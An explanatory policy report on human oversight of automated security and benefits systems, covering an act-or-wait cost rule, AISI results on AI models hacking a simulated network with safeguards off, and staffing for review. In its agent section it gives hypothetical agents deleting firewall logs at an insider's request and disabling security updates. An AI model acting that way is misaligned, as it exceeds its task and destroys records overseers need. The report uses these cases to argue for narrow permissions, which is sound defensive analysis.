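A security tool's mistakes can do more harm when it changes the systems staff depend on than when it only reports what it finds. Teams at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, spent two weeks using AI models to search for unsafe settings in a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. A model that wrongly reported a harmless setting would have wasted a few minutes of an engineer's time, but one that "corrected" that setting on the live platform might have locked everyone out.

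Active scans can also cause damage, because old industrial equipment may not cope with the messages they send. NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its guide to industrial security how a simple search for devices made a chip factory's control system hang and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. On an office network, the same search would normally go unnoticed. Someone who knows the equipment should therefore approve the scope of the scans before they begin, but individual scans don't need approval.

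An attacker who took over a scanner would also have its privileged credentials. Having a person approve each scan would do little to reduce this risk. It is better to give the scanner read-only credentials.

### A ladder of actions

According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to judge automated defences by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table suggests defaults for six common actions, based mainly on reach and reversibility. These defaults are not official rules.

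| Action | What a mistake could disrupt | How staff undo it | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a configuration | Almost nothing | Nothing to undo | No approval |
| Actively probe a device | The device, if it is old or fragile | Restart it | One approval for the whole schedule |
| Block an internet address | Everyone who connects from that address | Remove the block | Act at once, with a block that expires |
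| Isolate a laptop | One employee's work | Reconnect it | Act at once and alert an analyst |
| Patch a server | Everyone who uses the server | Restore the old version, if the server still starts | Test on a copy, then ask a person |
| Shut down a service | Everyone who depends on the service | Restart it and clear the backlog | Ask a person |

Patches and shutdowns should normally wait for approval from a human in the loop. Blocks and isolations need a human on the loop, who can reverse them. A human over the loop is enough for reading configurations and routine probing.

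The right default also depends on the target. Thousands of students at a university may share one internet address, so blocking it could shut them all out of a student aid website. Isolating an emergency dispatcher's laptop may be closer to shutting down a service than to isolating an ordinary laptop. A technically reversible action can also cause someone to miss a deadline, as the example of the locked-out benefits claimant showed.

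Small actions can also add up. Isolating one laptop looks minor, but a bad detection rule might isolate 20,000 within minutes. An agency could let the tool isolate, say, 20 laptops an hour and require approval for any more.

Software can often do something useful while it waits for approval. If it suspects an intruder on a payments server, for example, it can block the suspicious connection at once and leave the server running while an official decides whether to shut the server down.

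### A rule for acting or waiting

The trade-off can be written as a simple rule. It is an illustration, not an established standard, and it uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that the alert is real.
- C is the cost of acting wrongly.
- r is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer would stop.
- D is the damage an attacker does per hour of delay.
- T is the wait in hours.
- k is the cost of the review.

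If the tool acts at once, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p)C. If it waits, the reviewer stops a share r of the wrong actions, which saves r(1 − p)C on average. But the agency pays k for the review, and a real attacker gets T more hours, which costs pDT on average. The tool should therefore act at once if:

r(1 − p)C < pDT + k

Here are two invented cases. In both, p is 0.6, r is 0.8, the wait is half an hour and a review costs $10.

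| | Isolate a laptop | Shut down a payments server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting wrongly (C) | $200 | $2 million |
| Damage per hour of delay (D) | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected saving from review, r(1 − p)C | $64 | $640,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting, pDT + k | $1,510 | $15,010 |
| Result | Act at once | Wait |

Neither result is close. For the laptop, waiting is worthwhile only if a reviewer answers within about a minute. For the payments server, waiting is better as long as somebody answers within about 21 hours. If an alert comes at six on Friday evening and nobody sees it until nine on Monday morning, the expected cost of waiting is about $1.9 million, and the tool should shut the server down by itself. An agency that wants to avoid this needs someone on call at weekends.

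The laptop result depends heavily on p, the probability that an alert is real. In the invented agency with 10,100 alerts a day, only 1 per cent were real, which puts p at 0.01. Review then saves $158 on average and waiting costs $35, so the tool should no longer isolate laptops without approval. A score of 60 out of 100 from the tool does not mean that p is 0.6. To estimate p, staff have to check what share of past alerts with that score turned out to be real.

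If the reviewer approves everything, r is zero and waiting gains nothing. The value of r will probably be low unless the reviewer has information that the tool lacks.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that reviewers never reject a real alert. If they instead wrongly dismiss 5 per cent of real alerts about the payments server, and each attack they let through costs $30 million, the expected cost of waiting rises by $900,000 (0.6 × 0.05 × $30 million), and the tool should act at once.

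It also assumes that acting stops the attack, that damage builds up at a steady rate, and that one mistake doesn't make others more likely. In real attacks, damage builds up less evenly. An intruder may do none for three weeks and then copy a whole database in ten minutes.

An agency also shouldn't simply include harm to people's rights in C. The other harms in these examples fall on the agency, which can reasonably trade them off against each other, but a claimant who loses her rent money gains nothing from the agency's better security. Measuring the harm in money also makes it look small when the person is poor. HMRC's compensation for its child benefit checks averaged about £63 a person, and with a figure like that for C, the rule would favour stopping almost anyone's payments immediately. The law may also entitle the claimant to a hearing regardless of its cost.

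The agency should first ask whether the action would take something from a person, and apply the rule only if it would not. An economist might object that governments put prices on injuries and even deaths when they plan roads, and that officials tend to ignore harms that have no price. That is a good reason to estimate these harms when deciding how many reviewers to hire, but the estimate should not decide whether a particular claimant gets a hearing.

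### How fast attacks have become

The best case for acting quickly comes from tests of AI attackers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Zero Energy had stronger defences than the small network that an AI model had first beaten in April, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in.

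GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and estimated costs:

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

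The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three caveats to the results. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could do the same to a real agency with the version on sale.

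The lack of a security team in the test matters most here, because defenders might have noticed the attack early and stopped it, or noticed it only near the end. The test therefore can't show how long an agency would have between the first alert and serious damage. But the attack times give a rough idea of which delays are dangerous. A half-hour wait is about a tenth as long as the fastest attempt, and is often tolerable if the alert comes early. A weekend without staff is long enough for four median-length attacks in a row.

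The low cost may matter as much as the speed. Someone who can attack a network for $168 can afford to attack many at once. Agencies would then receive more real alerts, reviewers would fall behind, and the wait for approval could grow from half an hour to half a day.

Attackers outside the laboratory are also using AI. In November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. Earlier that month, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both reports can be true if attackers are mostly using AI against old weaknesses. In that case, an agency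 that has been slow to install ordinary updates would gain more from catching up than from letting software shut down its servers.

### Why defenders can't simply match that speed

The NCSC's proposed Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. The centre expects attackers to automate whole intrusions soon, which would leave defenders fewer chances to detect and respond to them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

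Yet Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, makes one of the better arguments for going slowly. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he contrasts attackers' largely technical problems with defenders' political ones. Software can easily check whether an attack has worked, but checking whether a defence has worked is much harder, since a quiet week may mean that the defence succeeded or that nobody attacked.

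Mistakes are also more serious for defenders than for attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails can try again, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. As Martin reports, Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He recommended starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for analysts, and acknowledged that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough to deploy.

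Requiring a person to weigh each action goes too far if that includes isolating a laptop or blocking an address for an hour. Many security tools already do this automatically, and a mistake usually does little harm. Chismon's argument is much stronger for patches and shutdowns.

### The CrowdStrike update

A faulty CrowdStrike update on 19 July 2024 shows how much damage a defensive action can do without any attacker. CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. It sent Windows computers a file to help the software detect new attack techniques. The file did not match what the software was built to handle, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and some American emergency call centres had trouble answering calls.

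CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Many could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. An agency judging whether it can undo an action should therefore imagine that the action has gone wrong. For example, an isolated laptop must keep a connection to the security team's console, or nobody will be able to release it remotely.

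An approval step might not have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had a fault and passed the file, and a manager who saw that result would probably have approved the file too. Trying the file on a few hundred computers first would almost certainly have exposed the problem. In the rule, r would have been close to zero for the manager and close to one for the trial.

Customers had little chance to intervene. Many had set the program to install new versions late so that others would find any faults first, but those settings did not cover this type of file. CrowdStrike later began releasing such files in stages and gave customers more control over when they arrive. Before buying a tool, agencies should ask the supplier how it releases updates and how much control customers have over them, because a tool that updates itself can bypass an agency's process for approving patches.

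### The November 2026 outages

A run of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether organisations are now patching too fast. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, described them for the Associated Press:

| Date | Organisation | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Partly a failure during a server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer |
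| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its failure.

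Only the NSA's outage is directly connected to hurried security work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after staff patched them in response to October's urgent PHP alert. AI had helped find the flaws described in that alert. Clayton's account is consistent with the NSA's, since routine maintenance often includes patching, but the two accounts don't show whether haste caused the outage or the patch would have failed at any speed.

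The outages are therefore modest evidence for caution. Microsoft had started installing the fix months earlier, so a longer wait for approval might not have revealed the defect. Waiting also has risks. Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote a person familiar with the incident as saying that attackers breached an unclassified CIA system in the same month.

The act-or-wait rule needs changing for patches, because a patch can break a server even when the flaw is real. The agency should compare the chance that the patch breaks something with the chance that an attacker strikes before the patch is installed. Suppose a patch has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $500,000 outage, and a day of testing would catch nine in ten such failures. Testing then saves $9,000 on average (0.9 × 0.02 × $500,000). If the test costs $500 and the chance of a $3 million break-in during that day is 1 in 1,000, waiting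 costs an average of $3,500, so the agency should test first. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and the chance is 1 in 100, waiting costs an average of $30,500, so the agency should patch at once.

This is why CISA's question about whether attackers have exploited a flaw is useful. For the same reason, agencies should probably try shortening the test before they skip it. If two hours of testing on a copy of the server reveals most failures, even an urgent patch can usually wait that long.

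### AI agents

An ordinary security tool can do only a few things, whereas an AI agent plans its own steps towards a goal and may choose some that nobody expected. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and cybersecurity agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

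In one example, an agent that installs patches can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to patch every device and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, deleting records that investigators might need. In another example, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

A busy manager could easily have approved the insider's request, since most of it was legitimate. It is safer to give the patching agent no power to delete logs. An approval step helps only if the reviewer sees the exact commands the agent is about to run, and an agent may run hundreds of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the NCSC's warning that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review.

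An agency should therefore place an agent on the ladder according to the most disruptive thing its permissions allow, whatever its assigned task. An agent that only summarises alerts but has an administrator's password belongs on the same rung as tools that can shut down a service. If the agency takes the password away, the agent can summarise alerts without approval.

A strict reading of the guidance would bar agents from patching important servers. The NCSC helped write that guidance, but it is also planning agents that fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The two positions are consistent only if Cyber Shield's agents stay within narrow limits until research shows they can safely do more.

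### Industrial control systems

Approval matters most where computers run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. In December 2025, CISA and agencies from several allied countries published principles for using AI in these systems. The agencies hold people responsible for safety and say language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. They also advise operators to keep a human in the loop for important decisions and to make sure an AI component can fail without stopping the plant.

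Disconnecting a suspicious office computer from the network usually leaves it in a harmless state, but disconnecting a water pump may not. If security software disconnects the controller that regulates chlorine, the pump may keep running at its last setting, stop, or dose the water wrongly, depending on how engineers built it. Disconnecting the controller should therefore require approval from someone who runs the plant. A security analyst may know much more about the intruder but probably won't know how the disconnection would affect the water.

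## How should an agency decide where to put a human?

An agency should first establish how a system's output affects people, then decide whether someone must approve each case, watch the system or review its overall results. Any decision that takes something away from someone or calls for discretion should normally require a person's approval. The agency must also test whether that person catches errors, because many reviewers in experiments did not.

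### Six questions, in order

1. What does the system produce, and what happens as a result? "A fraud score" is only half an answer. "A fraud score that stops the next payment if it exceeds 80" is a full one. The agency should follow the output into other offices, where it may have effects that the people who run the software never see.
2. Could the result affect a person's rights, income or safety? It helps to imagine that the output is wrong and ask who would suffer first. If it would be a technician, the system is probably a security tool. If it would be a tenant who can't pay her rent, the system is making or shaping a decision about a person.
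3. Does the decision involve discretion? This includes judging whether somebody is telling the truth, as well as choosing between lawful options. Sometimes the law has already reserved the decision for a person. Roe and Turnipseed (2026), in *Keeping Humans in Command*, give the example of US federal purchasing, where the official who chooses the winning bid must make an independent assessment.
4. How hard is a mistake to undo, and how long can the action wait? For an action on a machine, the agency can use the act-or-wait rule. For a decision about a person, it should count the days until her rent or her next filing deadline falls due.
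5. Which human role follows from these answers? The table below suggests defaults, although the law may demand more.
6. How can the person affected get the result changed? Someone who did not make the decision should hear the appeal, with access to evidence other than the software's output, and soon enough to prevent serious harm.

| What the system does | Default human role |
|---|---|
| Refuses, stops or reduces something a person would otherwise have, or accuses someone | In the loop |
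| Makes a decision about a person that needs discretion | In the loop |
| Grants what a person asked for under a fixed rule | Over the loop, with random checks |
| Changes a machine in a way that staff can quickly undo | On the loop |
| Changes a machine in a way that disrupts many people or is slow to undo | In the loop, unless waiting would be worse |
| Only reports on machines | Over the loop |

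The third row is more lenient on approvals than on refusals because an approved applicant has little to complain about. But a wrong approval still costs public money and may leave the applicant with a debt.

### Why classification comes first

An agency that decides the human's role first can use that role to justify a lower risk class for the system. If an official already signs every letter, managers will be tempted to call the software only decision support and skip the testing. The European Commission's draft guidelines rule this out, but the US federal memo leaves it partly open.

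The class also determines who the reviewer should be. If a department treats a log-in detector as a security tool, it will ask a network analyst to check the alerts. Once the detector locks claimants out of their accounts, the reviewer also needs to know about benefit deadlines and be able to extend them.

Classifying tools also saves work. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommend that state and local governments match their rules to the scope and risk of each use and keep the guidelines for low-risk tools simple. A department that has 40 tools and hasn't classified them will probably review all of them poorly. But the team that wants a tool has a reason to classify it leniently, so someone outside the team should approve the classification.

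### What makes a reviewer's role real

George Mason University (2026) recommends specifying in advance what triggers a review, what information the reviewer needs, what authority she has and what happens if she is unavailable. Agencies can easily forget to plan for her absence. If the only trained reviewer is on holiday, the case should wait without loss to the claimant, and the software should not decide it by default.

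The reviewer needs information that the software did not use, such as the claimant's own account or an employer's reply. If nothing she could find would prove the output wrong, the agency shouldn't count on her to catch errors.

She also needs enough time for each case. An agency can estimate this by timing careful staff on a few dozen cases without the software. *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, in the trade magazine Architecture & Governance, gives an invented example of how review can become cursory. A team approves 40 messages a day, and within six months its average review time falls from four minutes to 22 seconds. Nobody has broken a rule, but the whole day's review now takes less than 15 minutes. Benefits offices are especially vulnerable to this. Nava, a company that builds digital services for governments, says designers of AI agents usually assume the user has time to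 pause and review, while caseworkers have far less room for error.

Disagreeing with the software should take about as much effort as agreeing with it. Nevada's employment department has bought an AI tool to draft rulings on unemployment appeals. A referee who disagrees with a draft revises it, and the department investigates the discrepancy, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. This is a good arrangement if the department investigates the software, but a referee who expects it to investigate her own judgment may find it easier to sign the draft.

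An agency can test whether reviewers catch errors by secretly mixing in cases whose right answers it knows. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The results distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, which the override rate does not. Some of the test cases should contain no error, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

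If the software chooses which cases a person sees, staff should also examine a random sample of the others. Otherwise the agency won't learn about the applicants the software wrongly ranked low or the fraud it missed.

The agency needs to log the software's output and version, the documents the reviewer opened, the time she took, and her decision and reasons. Managers should use the times to find reviews that were too short to be genuine, not to make staff work faster.

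Finally, a named official must be able to stop the system, and the office must be able to work without it. A department that has dismissed everyone who could decide a claim by hand will hesitate to switch off software it knows is faulty.

### AI agents in a benefits office

Eight states had AI agents in production by early 2026, according to *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO). An agent may take dozens of steps on one case, so a single approval at the end can come too late. Requiring approval at every step is not much better, because a reviewer who has to approve 50 steps an hour will soon stop reading them.

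It is better to restrict what the agent can do and require approval at a few set points. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a written profile for each deployment that turns an organisation's general policy into specific rules for what the agent may do. A one-page profile for an agent that drafts benefits decisions could let it read one claimant's file, search the law and write a draft, but not open other files, send letters or alter payments. The agent would have to ask an official before requesting a document from an employer or changing a claimant's record, and the official would see the exact request or change.

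The Urban Institute, a think tank in Washington, published a guide to such agents for state and local governments on 19 August 2026. Cressman (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, addresses people who build agents for non-experts, and gives separate advice on agents for staff and for the public. The playbook has four principles, which a benefits office might apply as follows:

| Principle | Possible use in a benefits office |
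|---|---|
| Define a clear purpose and measure success | Count correct decisions as well as fast ones |
| Provide oversight and ownership | Name one manager who answers for the agent and can suspend it |
| Minimise known risks | Remove permissions that the task does not need |
| Create an accessible audit trail | Keep records that an appeals referee can read without a programmer's help |

Cressman accepts that small teams and early projects may not meet every goal, and advises them to focus on their agent's main risks, document what they cannot address and why, and plan to close the gaps later. This is sensible if the gap is an unfinished dashboard, but it would be dangerous if a department listed "human review of refusals" as a gap and launched anyway. The department should therefore decide beforehand which goals are conditions for launch.

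The playbook is not meant for organisations that buy a general chatbot for all their staff. It therefore does not cover a caseworker who pastes a claimant's file into such a chatbot and asks whether the claimant qualifies, although the answer may influence the decision as much as a purpose-built agent's would.

### An invented unemployment department

Suppose a state unemployment department has 3,000 computers and three automated systems. The federal AI memo does not bind it, but states must meet the conditions of the federal grants that pay for running their unemployment programmes. *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16*, which the U.S. Department of Labor issued in 2015 and still lists as active, sets out these conditions for overpayments and fraud.

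The staffing figures assume that each employee spends 30 hours a week on cases.

| | Vulnerability scanner | Fraud score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A list of suspected flaws | A score for each claim | A draft decision on eligibility |
| Class | Security tool | Decision support that affects people's income | Decision support that affects people's income |
| Human role | Over the loop | In the loop before any payment stops | In the loop for every decision |
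| Staff | 1 technician | 14 investigators | 11 adjudicators |
| Does review work? | Share of planted flaws that staff fix on time | Agreement with a second investigator who has not seen the score | Share of planted errors that adjudicators catch |

The scanner reports 30,000 findings a fortnight, but many are the same missing update on different machines, so they require only 150 separate fixes. Deciding on these takes 50 hours at 20 minutes each, which one technician can do in the 60 hours available. Patches to the server that pays claims should still wait for approval. The technician also keeps test machines with 40 known flaws. If the scanner finds 38 of them but staff fix only 20 on time, the department needs more people to install updates rather than a better scanner. Claimants don't need a way to appeal a scan, but staff need a way to report false findings.

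### The fraud score

The department planned to let the fraud software hold a payment whenever a claim scored above 80. Under the first question in the procedure, this hold is the real decision, and it would break federal rules for most claimants. Once a state has found someone eligible, it must presume she remains eligible until it decides otherwise. It may not suspend or delay her payments while it investigates.

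Under the same letter, staff must independently verify what a computer match appears to show, tell the claimant about any conflict in the evidence, and let her respond. Only agency staff may find fraud, because doing so requires judging credibility and intent. The Labor Department issued the letter in October 2015, two months after Michigan stopped MiDAS from making fraud findings automatically.

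The department therefore changes the design so that a high score opens an investigation while payments continue. The presumption of continued eligibility does not apply to someone whose first claim is still undecided, so an investigator can check a suspicious new claim before the first payment. If software has raised doubts about the claimant's identity, the state must act quickly, notify her and give her a chance to respond, according to a letter from the U.S. Department of Labor (2022).

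Paying people during an investigation costs money. Suppose the software flags 240 existing claimants a week, 72 of them turn out to be ineligible, the benefit is $400 a week, and an investigation takes two weeks. If the department keeps paying during the investigation, the 72 ineligible people will receive $57,600, and the department may never recover all of it. If it holds the payments instead, the 168 eligible people will go without a total of $134,400 for two weeks, and some of them will miss their rent.

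The investigators' work consists of:

- 240 flagged claims at 90 minutes each, or 360 hours
- 10 closed cases that a second investigator repeats without seeing the score, or 15 hours
- half-hour checks of the records for 90 random claims that the software did not flag, or 45 hours

This adds up to 420 hours a week, enough work for 14 people. If the second investigators often reach different conclusions, the department should not trust the first investigators' findings of fraud. If the random claims contain nearly as many problems as the flagged ones, the score is useless. The random checks should begin with records because, under the 2015 letter, a state needs reliable evidence of a problem before it can require more information from a claimant.

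With only seven investigators, the department could raise the threshold until the software flagged 100 claims a week. It would miss more fraud but still examine every flag properly.

### The language model

The drafting system resembles Nevada's, which Google runs. Nevada's contract requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and failed to use all the documents. The department's director said it had fixed both problems, but that getting accurate rulings was taking much longer than expected.

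Officials told the Nevada Independent that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, and that human review would add 10 to 30. Without AI, the same work takes between 10 minutes and several hours. The tool may therefore slow down the simplest appeals and speed up the complicated ones, where a 30-minute review is least likely to be enough. State Senator Skip Daly doubted that the tool would save much if people still had to check its work, and worried that they would get comfortable relying on it.

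*Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry from the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, credited the tool with cutting turnaround by up to 75 per cent. The Nevada Independent later reported that the department was still weeks away from using it. That figure is therefore very unlikely to reflect ordinary work on live appeals, and other states should not plan their staffing around it.

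In the invented department, the model drafts 870 initial decisions a week. If 90 per cent are correct, 87 are wrong. Managers mix in 30 test drafts, some with planted errors like those in Nevada's early tests, and remove them before any letters go out. Reviewing all 900 drafts at 20 minutes each takes 300 hours. Staff also decide 30 of the real cases from scratch, without seeing the draft, to find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. At an hour each, these bring the weekly total to 330 hours, which requires 11 adjudicators. Deciding all 870 cases by hand at an hour each would require 29 adjudicators.

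Management will notice that cutting the review from 20 minutes to five would save another seven or eight posts. The planted errors would show how many more wrong drafts adjudicators would miss. If they catch 80 per cent in 20 minutes but only 30 per cent in five, the number of wrong decisions reaching the public would rise from about 17 a week to 61. Managers should combine several weeks of results before drawing conclusions, because with so few test drafts a single week's catch rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points or more.

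Many of these cases depend on why somebody left a job, and the worker and the employer often disagree. An adjudicator should read both accounts and note a provisional answer before she opens the draft. This takes time, but it may keep her from adopting the model's version of events. The department should use its test drafts to find out whether it helps.

The law guarantees anyone refused unemployment benefits a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. Nevada plans to use its model in these appeals, which exist to catch mistakes in the original decision. A department that used the same model for both the original decision and the appeal could repeat the same error, so the invented department's referees hear appeals without the model.

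### The dispute over staffing

The invented department needs 26 people to supervise three systems, and many agencies would say they can't spare them. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department security lead who called a human in the loop "untenable", made this argument at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. His department did lose 21 per cent of its workforce in 2025, as Gustin and Aldhous (2026) calculated in *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts*.

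Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to staff. Will reports that Rojas would give agents "minimal privileges, minimal role". He would let them run without a person only if the agency had a good framework for managing risk, an analysis of its networks and a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal systems and the internet. The agency would also have to monitor the networks and tools continuously.

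Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He thought AI already posed a real threat to security, and compared using it to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands it over remains responsible for the consequences. In the remarks Will quotes, he did not explain where the reviewers would come from.

Rojas's approach suits the scanner, which needs one technician and could run safely with few privileges. It protects claimants much less. His conditions limit the damage an agent can do to a network, but a fraud score can cost someone her income while changing only one field in a database, and an agent behind a perfect buffer can still draft an unjust refusal.

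One reply to Rojas is that an agency which cannot staff the review of decisions about people should not automate those decisions. Otherwise it saves on salaries by leaving claimants to deal with its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) supports part of this reply, urging states to ask whether to use AI at all before they ask how. Automation may not reduce the staff's workload either, since the Roosevelt Institute warns that public workers with little control over new technology can face new kinds of errors and more work.

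But refusing to automate doesn't solve the staff shortage either. A department that can't find 11 adjudicators to review drafts can't find 29 to decide every claim by hand. Nevada built a large backlog of appeals during the pandemic, and a claimant who waits months for a careful human decision may be worse off than one who gets a slightly less careful decision next week.

The reply is more convincing if it applies only to decisions that go against someone. Suppose the department has just five adjudicators, and half of the 870 drafts either refuse a claim or approve one that the employer disputes. Reviewing those 435 drafts at 20 minutes each takes 145 of the 150 hours available. If state law allowed it, the department could issue the undisputed approvals automatically and spend the remaining five hours on spot checks. With only two adjudicators, it could not review all the refusals and should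 hold any it has not reviewed.
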